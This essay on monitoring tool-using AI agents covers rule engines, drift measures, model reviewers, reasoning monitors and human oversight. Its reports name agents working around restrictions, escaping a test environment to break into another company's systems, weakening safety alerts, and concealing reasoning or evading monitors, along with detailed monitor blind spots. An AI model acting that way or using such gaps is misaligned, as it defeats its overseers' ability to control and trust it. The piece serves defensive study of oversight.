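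Action records often lack the details needed to check them against rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve fields for every event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state of the affected object before and after the action. The harness has all of this when it runs a tool call, so storing it takes little extra work.

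*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), adds that logs should reveal tampering and, where necessary, leave out personal data. Leaving out personal data can hinder detection, since a log without account numbers can't show that an account was changed. The firm could replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the log, so that a changed account would still be visible.

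### A rule for bank transfers

MI9 turns each rule into a finite-state machine, a simple program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events arrive. Its example is a rule that a manager must approve bank transfers:

1. The machine starts in an idle state.
2. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves to "pending approval" and a 60-second clock starts.
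3. If a manager's approval arrives within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer.
4. If the clock runs out first, the machine can report a violation, which goes straight to the part of MI9 that restricts agents.

Suppose the invoice agent calls the transfer tool at 10:00:00. If the manager approves at 10:00:40, the rule is satisfied. If she hasn't approved by 10:01:00, the rule is violated, and the money has already been gone for about a minute unless the harness held the transfer while the machine was in its pending state.

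Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they intend such a hold. They write that the engine blocks violations before completion and that approval must precede use, which implies one. But another of their sample rules requires an approval after a write to a database, and that rule can only be broken once the write has happened.

This reflects a general difference between rules about the past and rules about the future. A program can check "no transfer without an earlier approval" when the agent proposes a transfer, but it can't decide "every transfer is eventually approved" until the run is over. ContrAgent, the system in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), blocks an action only if it breaks a rule in a way that no later event could fix. Under the "eventually" rule, it would let the invoice agent's unapproved transfer through and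 record a failure on Friday evening, when the run ends. The rule language in Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL* (2026) also leaves such rules to a review of the finished run. A firm that wants to prevent bad payments should therefore write rules that depend only on what has already happened, wherever it can.

Some quantities can't be checked against a limit in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, points out that nobody knows how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) a model call will use until it is complete. A hard limit on tokens therefore stops the agent only after it has exceeded the limit. Spending limits are easier to enforce because the request states the amount of the transfer.

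The transfer rule has two more gaps. As described, it checks only the type of tool call and the approver's role. If the agent requests two transfers within a minute and the manager approves one, the rule doesn't link her approval to a specific payment. Kekatos and colleagues want each approval to name the exact payee and amount. MI9 also runs a separate machine for each agent. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details and its sub-agent pays the next invoice, neither agent's machine receives both events, so a rule against that combination would miss it unless someone merged the two event streams.

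### When an approval arrives late

Events can reach a monitor out of order, so MI9 briefly buffers and sorts them. Wang and colleagues claim that events that arrive too late to be sorted can cause missed violations but never false alarms, and that the system will therefore never halt legitimate work by mistake. They call this guarantee critical for adoption by companies.

The transfer rule is a counterexample. Suppose the manager approves at 10:00:40, but a network fault delays the report of her approval until 10:01:20. At 10:01:00 the engine has a record of the transfer but not of the approval, just as if she had never approved, so it reports a violation. If the engine waits another ten seconds for late reports, it raises the same false alarm at 10:01:10. A rule that requires approval before the transfer has the same problem whenever the report of the transfer arrives before the report of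 the approval.

The claim holds for some rules. If a rule allows at most 250 transfers in a run, for example, a delayed event can only make the count too low. But the claim fails for any rule in which one event makes another acceptable, such as a time limit on approvals, which is the first use Wang and colleagues list for the engine.

When the harness holds transfers, such a false alarm only delays a supplier's payment, which is usually better than losing the payment. But a firm that believes its alarms are never false may restrict an agent that did nothing wrong. The engine could avoid most of these cases by querying the approval system directly before it reports a violation. Xiao and colleagues partly address the problem by splitting each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee by the agent. If the assumption is that approvals arrive promptly, ContrAgent still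 blocks the transfer when an approval is late, but it can attribute the failure to the network.

### Measuring drift

Rules about sequences are also poorly suited to amounts. To catch a €45,000 invoice that the agent pays in five instalments, a monitor has to keep a running total for each supplier. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, explains that simple temporal logic handles only true-or-false statements. It has no arithmetic, so it can't directly express a rate over a rolling period. Richer languages can, and ContrAgent includes counters and sums, but someone still has to know in advance which total to track.

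MI9 compares an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline to detect changes that nobody anticipated. Each of the agent's goals has its own baseline, because an agent that moves from paying invoices to answering queries will have good reasons to use different tools.

Suppose the invoice agent also answers questions from suppliers. When it declares this goal, 70% of its tool calls normally read mail, 25% look something up in the ledger and 5% change supplier records. This week the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. For data like this, MI9 uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $p$ and $q$ lie from their average $m$, here 60%, 25% and 15%:

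$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The first sum is about 0.076 and the second about 0.053, which gives a divergence of about 0.065 bits. The scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A fivefold increase in changes to supplier records therefore produces only a small divergence, even though a firm would want to know about it.

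The number of calls determines whether a divergence of 0.065 is large. If the week contained 20 calls, chance alone would produce a divergence of around 0.05 or more about one time in twenty. With 200 calls, chance would produce only about 0.005 or more that often, and would almost never produce 0.065. MI9 sets its thresholds according to how much the agent's behaviour varied in the past.

This measure can miss slow drift. If the share of record changes rises by one percentage point a week, it reaches 25% after 20 weeks, but the divergence between the first week and the second is about 0.0004 bits, no more than chance produces in a thousand calls. A system that compares the agent only with its recent past would never raise an alarm. A fixed baseline would eventually reveal the drift, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the work changes for an innocent reason, such as several suppliers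 moving their offices. Thresholds based on past variation make drift even harder to detect, because steady drift adds to that variation and so raises the thresholds.

A wrongly declared goal is harder to deal with. If the agent declares that it is now updating supplier records, MI9 uses the baseline for that goal, under which a 25% share of changes may be normal. Wang and colleagues anticipate this and have MI9 check a declared goal against the agent's behaviour and outside information before it adopts a new baseline. But if the agent then updates supplier records, its behaviour matches the declared goal. Only outside information, such as the absence of any request from the firm, could show that nobody wanted the work done.

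A measure of tool use also doesn't capture what the agent does with the tools. The invoice agent makes the same five calls whether it pays an honest supplier or a fraudster. MI9 can compare numerical data as well, using a statistical test of whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones. A firm could apply this test to transfer sizes, but it would not help if the fraudster charges the usual amount. For these reasons, MI9 reasonably treats drift only as a risk factor, which can lead to closer monitoring or human review, and not as a violation.

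### How well MI9 did in its own test

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and, under a separate prompt, judged the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs. They compared MI9 with two existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each combined with a program that enforces written policies.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
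|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| False alarms as a share of detections | 0.0121% | 0.0242% | 0% |
| Violations with an earlier warning sign | 0.672 | 0.341 | 0.107 |
| Attempted violations blocked | 0.578 | 0.116 | 0.020 |

MI9 detected nearly everything but blocked only about 58% of attempts. With the same results, the invoice firm would find out about almost every bad payment but still lose the money on about four in ten.

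The paper calls the second row the "false positive rate". That term normally means the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, but Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by all detections. Their figure therefore depends heavily on how common violations are, and about 65% of the scenarios contained an attack. If a monitor caught every violation and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, about 0.5% of its detections would be false on this mix of scenarios. In a firm where one case in a thousand is a violation, about 91% of its detections would be false. The figure also reflects very few errors. If it is an average over scenarios, as the other scores are, a single scenario with one false alarm among eight detections would account for the whole 0.0121%.

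The paper's text puts MI9's lead over OpenTelemetry at 5.55%, but the detection rates differ by 5.83 points, or 6.2% in relative terms. This discrepancy matters far less than the design of the test. The model wrote the traces in MI9's own event format, including goals and plans, and the two competing tools didn't receive the cognitive events. MI9's lead may therefore mostly show that goals and plans help a monitor when a model has written them down neatly, which real agents often don't do.

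The scenarios also fit MI9's stated purpose poorly. Wang and colleagues designed it for goal drift, skipped approvals, excessive delegated authority and coordination failures between agents, and they put harms from training data outside its scope. Yet by their labels, the 671 attacks include 148 cases of model inversion (extracting private data from a model) and 111 of data poisoning, but only 9 of privilege escalation. They acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

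### Rules tested on real agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues applied approval rules to recordings of real agents. Most of the recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, chat and banking tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions. The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as a payment or a deletion, and used MonPoly, an established monitoring program, to check the recordings against them.

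For agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. That false alarm rate is too high for a firm to block payments whenever a rule is triggered, and a reviewer would soon start to ignore the alarms.

This is largely because of the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so no run contains an approval and the payment rule flags every payment. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Approval rules would make more sense there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks for measuring detection. None of the attack recordings has timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule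 like MI9's 60-second limit. Kekatos and colleagues showed that MonPoly can handle such limits, but only on logs they wrote themselves.

Their results show how much it matters whether the harness holds each call until the check is complete. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. A harness that holds calls could have stopped both groups, while one that lets them through could have stopped only the first. The difference is much larger for STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from steps that look harmless one by one. Alarms came in time for 354 of these attacks if the harness holds calls, and for 57 if it doesn't. STAC exaggerates the difference because it always puts the harmful step last. The results also come from replays in which nothing was blocked, and a blocked agent might try another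 route.

A more specific rule reduces the false alarms by flagging only payments to anyone who doesn't appear in earlier account data, rather than every payment. In the banking runs, this lowered the rate of flagged harmless runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These rates are lower than the banking figures above because they concern a single rule. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement also appeared in 700 runs across many models.

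The new rule relies on the record, which an attacker can write to. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that listed the attacker's account in the format of a normal transaction, 94% of the flagged payments passed as payments to a known recipient. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. The trick then never worked, and the rule lost no detections.

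The invoice agent's fraud would still get through. The agent changed the bank details in the ledger on Monday, so a genuine lookup in the real ledger on Wednesday returns the fraudster's account. Kekatos and colleagues also propose that a recipient count as known only if the firm dealt with them before the session began. This condition would catch the fraud if the session covers the whole week, but they couldn't test it because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

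*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks rules while the agent works. When the model starts to write a tool call, Agent-C tests whether the run could still comply with all the rules after that call. If it couldn't, Agent-C makes the model write a different call. The rules can refer to the details of earlier calls and to the current state of the firm's systems. For example, a rule can let the agent open an order only after it has identified the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

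With Agent-C, the share of τ-bench runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In one test, a customer who had paid by card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it, but when run with Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

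The 100% follows from the design, which guarantees that only calls complying with the rules go through. It shows that the software works, but the rules may still leave something out. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the firm's data during the run. That assumption fails if a clerk edits the ledger while the invoice agent is working.

The older *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules, each made up of a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule pauses a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient isn't a family member. AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by a programming agent and every hazardous action by simulated household robots, but the share of safe tasks completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so a firm that doesn't know what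 will go wrong should expect weaker results. In tests by Kamath and colleagues on open-weight models, agents followed the rules in 82.3% of cases with AgentSpec, compared with 37.8% without a safeguard.

Compliance also depends on what the harness does after it blocks a call. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows of 2 to 50 tool calls. In one setting, the harness blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, and agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. In the other setting, the harness ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Four models did worse in this setting than in any other, including the one with no enforcement, because a stopped agent can't go back and do the missing steps. For the invoice agent, a firm would want warnings for steps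 out of order and a strict hold on transfers.

Rules of this kind check the structure of a run, so they can miss harm that is only in the text. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their approval rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records with many cases of unsafe advice, misinformation and leaked private data. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. A rule from Elkoussy and Perez goes a little further by requiring every name, file path and number in an agent's final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. This would catch the invoice agent if the agent reported a payment under an invoice number that doesn't exist. It wouldn't catch the agent if it falsely reported that a real invoice matches its purchase order, because every item in the report is genuine and a reviewer has to understand the sentence to know that it is false.

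## Using a model to judge a whole trajectory

A fixed rule can catch the agent paying the €45,000 invoice in five instalments, but only if someone thought to total the payments to each supplier. The agent could also avoid the required signature by asking the supplier to split the bill, or by having several sub-agents each pay a part. The firm would object to each method for the same reason, but it would need a separate rule for each. A rule against all split payments would be too broad, because some contracts provide for payment in stages.

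Developers therefore give the trajectory to a second model and ask it, in the words of OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The second model can read the contract, find that it doesn't mention stages and infer that the instalments are meant to avoid the limit. It can also misread the contract or, unlike a rule engine, give different verdicts on the same record.

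### From a record to a verdict

The reviewing model receives the principal's instructions and the agent's tool calls. It may also receive the results of those calls and the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts. This extra material can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because a persuasive excuse could lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. It removes the tool results because files and web pages may contain instructions that an attacker has planted.

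The drawback is that the reviewer can't trace where information came from. If the invoice agent enters a new account number for a supplier, the reviewer can't determine whether the number came from an email or the agent made it up. But when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

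Anthropic tells the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording, check it against more than twenty rules and a few exceptions, and decide whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own initiative counts as unauthorised. If the accounts manager asks the agent to tidy the supplier records, her request doesn't cover entering new bank details.

The verdict can be a yes or no, or a score. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model scored each finished session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The invoice firm would need both scores, because a €9,000 transfer is equally hard to reverse whether or not the finance director ordered it.

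The firm also decides what happens after a bad verdict:

| Response | Effect on the agent | In the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | None | The payment goes on Friday's list |
| Alert | None until someone responds | The accounts manager gets a message |
| Hold | The proposed action doesn't run | The transfer waits, and other work continues |
| Pause | The whole session stops | No payments go out until she has looked |

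### Review before and after an action

If an action is held for review, the agent has to wait for a verdict. Review afterwards doesn't slow the agent and can take the results of its actions into account, but money may already have been lost by then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers.

Anthropic keeps the delay down by reviewing only some actions. Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without review. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case and gives a final verdict. Anthropic published these error rates:

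| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked calls from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless calls. On the 52 dangerous actions, it raises misses from about three to about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. At the invoice firm, the reviewer might treat an order to clear the backlog as permission to pay the disputed supplier.

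A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The harness stops it after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, and at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the invoice agent would have about four in a week of 1,000 steps. But an agent that persists with a harmful aim gets several attempts. If the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of three gets through is $1 - 0.83^3$, or about 43%.

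Later figures are better, though they come from different tests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the reviewer had blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) in a controlled study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for real use.

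An outside test gave much worse results. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, reports that of 253 actions, the system missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The scenarios deliberately varied how specific the request was and how far the damage could spread, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. The counts also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer because the harness had let them through as routine, so a better reviewer would not have caught them.

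Sub-agents need further checks. A reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's session would mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's, so every task would appear authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews a task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's own words are still available for comparison. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer checks its full history of actions, but flagging a problem at that point only adds a warning to the results.

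### OpenAI's long-running model

Anthropic's reviewer usually assesses one proposed action at a time, while the monitor described in OpenAI's July 2026 account assesses how a whole session is developing. OpenAI built the monitor after limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying, in one case for an hour, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. Some of its unwanted results came from steps that looked acceptable individually. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed this behaviour.

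OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. The model had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training on this helped it stay within them for longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the developing trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.
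- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect, including the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every missed action to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The account doesn't include the number of replays, the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught, or the false alarm rate. OpenAI does say that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Measuring the false alarm rate would require a sample of ordinary work, because the replays covered only tasks that had gone wrong.

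The replays also came from the same deployment that had shaped the safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor handles new kinds of failure. OpenAI notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The misses may have been low in severity partly by luck, because one was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine if it hadn't timed out. The quiet weeks after access returned are hard to interpret, since OpenAI had changed both the model and the monitoring and could count only the incidents it noticed. The account makes a good case for monitoring whole trajectories, but it doesn't establish how well this monitor works.

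### Monitoring internal coding agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that the company's earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring, which now uses an estimated computing power of about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

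OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect warning signs in a model's internal activity. They use little enough compute to run constantly but raise many false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes for further review. A violation that the probes miss therefore has a 5% chance of review, but if an agent repeats it twenty times and the probes miss it each time, the chance that at least one instance is reviewed is about 64%.

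Internal work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to a reviewing model, without probes. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window. If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent can read the available transcripts from the whole run, reconstruct the order of events and run code to check the evidence.

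This arrangement saves computing power but could miss a connection between distant steps. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and pays the supplier on Wednesday, a reviewer that sees only recent activity may find both steps normal. The investigator could connect them, but it starts only after a flag.

The system also takes time to respond. OpenAI is moving towards checking Codex at least every 30 minutes. Under its August procedure, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If each stage took its full 30 minutes, an invoice agent that makes 200 payments in a 40-hour week would make another seven or eight before anyone stopped it.

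How much that matters depends on how quickly the harm occurs. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a live case in September, it flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. These response times are fast enough for an attack that takes a day, but a bank transfer would need to be held until it had been checked. They also depend on the alerts continuing to work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026)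 reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened one of its internal monitoring systems.

### Written reasoning as evidence

OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning, while Anthropic deliberately withholds it from the reviewer that blocks actions. The argument for reading it is that actions often don't show why the agent took them. An invoice agent might pay in instalments because it misunderstood the contract or because it wanted to avoid needing a signature, and the ledger would look the same in both cases. In one of the cases that led OpenAI to pause access to its long-running model, the model wrote in its reasoning, and told the user, that it was working around a control. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring reasoning for intent to misbehave, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

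The text in a trajectory doesn't record everything that drives an agent's actions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented arguments for those answers. Similarly, an invoice agent could make a payment because a supplier's email told it to, then cite the contract as the reason.

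The 25% and 39% figures may exaggerate the problem. Exame also cites work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. A monitor could still learn something from such text, but the absence of a suspicious sentence wouldn't prove that nothing was wrong.

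Reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The test's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the higher miss rate. AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots, but that alone wouldn't explain why adding the reasoning made the results worse. Plausible excuses in the reasoning might explain it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on that danger. Exame mentions other experiments in which reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone had not revealed.

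A firm can get some of the benefit and avoid this risk by using two reviewers. One judges the actions without seeing the reasoning, the other reads the reasoning for signs of intent, and either can raise an alarm on its own. The second reviewer may add false alarms, but it can't cancel an alarm from the first. Anthropic also regards the two kinds of review as complementary.

### How readable current models are

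In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models still had little success when told to change their written reasoning. This reassured OpenAI, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't hide much in it.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, weakened that reassurance. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions to alter that reasoning text in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is also less likely to write down incriminating information and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

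The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning, so some of the drop may come from missed misbehaviour, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell how much comes from better behaviour.

OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how much models can work out without writing it down and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some changes in model design increased the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could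 increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

In December, AISI reached a similar view in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

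These tests mostly measure what models can do on request, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Monitoring only actions wouldn't avoid the problem, because in a simulated test, recent models also got past that kind of monitor more often than earlier models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

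## What human reviewers can and cannot do

Automated monitors pass doubtful cases to people. When a monitor holds one of the invoice agent's payments, the accounts manager must decide whether to send it, and if models become harder to monitor, more will depend on her. She can set terms before the agent's run, watch and step in during it, and audit the work afterwards.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, examines all three. Passi and Singh followed a team of biologists and computer scientists that tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code do ordinary work in a computational biology lab, and they interviewed people who build and use agents. They argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and has enough control to redirect it. The developers whose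 systems they observed mostly provided ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, partly because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button doesn't help the accounts manager if she doesn't know that the agent has changed a supplier's bank details. The detailed cases illustrate how oversight can fail, but they all come from one lab and can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

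### Setting terms before the run

Before a run, a user can set limits, such as a budget or a list of actions that need approval, and give guidance on how to do the work. Passi and Singh watched the lab team argue about how much guidance to give. With a sparse prompt, the agent has to choose its own method and may choose badly. A full prompt avoids this, but writing down every step takes much of the time that delegation was meant to save. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt made the run more expensive.

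Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, put much more weight on this stage. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns comes too late to prevent harm. They therefore want the principal to write a "normative agenda" before the run. It has four kinds of content, which the invoice firm might fill in like this:

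| Content | Example from the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay valid invoices on time, and put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | Transfers up to €10,000, and only to suppliers already in the ledger |
| Considerations | Small suppliers depend on prompt payment |
| Escalation triggers | Ask if a supplier's bank details have changed |

A list of permissions usually lacks these considerations. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to this pattern if she saw it. The invoice agent could similarly make small suppliers wait longest by always paying first whoever offers a discount for early payment, even though no single payment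 would break a limit.

Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to foresee every such case. After each run, the principal compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda. This requires software that can represent reasons as well as fixed rules, produce records a person can read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues suspect current agents don't meet these requirements, and argue that companies should postpone high-risk uses until they do.

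They also address who is accountable for the result. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster despite a sensible agenda and careful inspection, the finance director must still explain what happened, though she may deserve no blame. If the software failed to apply her agenda, the vendor must explain too, and neither party's duty reduces the other's.

The account is a philosophical argument without experiments. It relieves reviewers of less work than it may seem to, because people still receive escalation requests during the run, and the agenda improves only if someone reads the records afterwards. The bank can enforce a transfer limit whatever the agent does, but a consideration about small suppliers works only if the agent understands and follows it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could turn the documents and inspections into "oversight theatre".

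### Watching the run and auditing it

The invoice agent takes 25 steps an hour in a 40-hour week, so one clerk could follow it live. With ten such agents, she would have about 14 seconds per step. Passi and Singh say that developers often show users whatever is easiest to display, such as a scrolling list of tool calls. They recommend showing a few cues that let someone who knows the work recognise a failure in time.

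For example, one researcher in the lab plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so the two curves should move in opposite directions. If they don't, the analysis has already gone wrong. The invoice firm could similarly plot a running total for each supplier, where five instalments of one invoice would stand out.

A reviewer who checks a plot can still miss a consequential error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If an agent moves video frame labels between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the plotted curves look normal. In a ledger, a shift of one row could credit every payment to the wrong supplier without changing the weekly total.

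The lab team examines its agents' work after the runs, so the case shows what a person might watch for but provides little evidence about live supervision.

Auditing removes the time pressure but not the volume of material. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

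An auditor who checks only the answer saves this time but can miss a bad method. In the lab, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data for the whole group instead of calculating averages for each fly and then averaging those across the group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result passed the automatic test, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the steps. The invoice agent could likewise check one invoice, report that all 200 match their purchase orders, and happen to be right. The firm would then have reason to trust a method that may fail the following week.

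### The arithmetic of alerts

With a monitor, people don't have to read every action, but it can still flag more than they can review. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents like the invoice agent, which together take a million actions a week, and 100 of these actions are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
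|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

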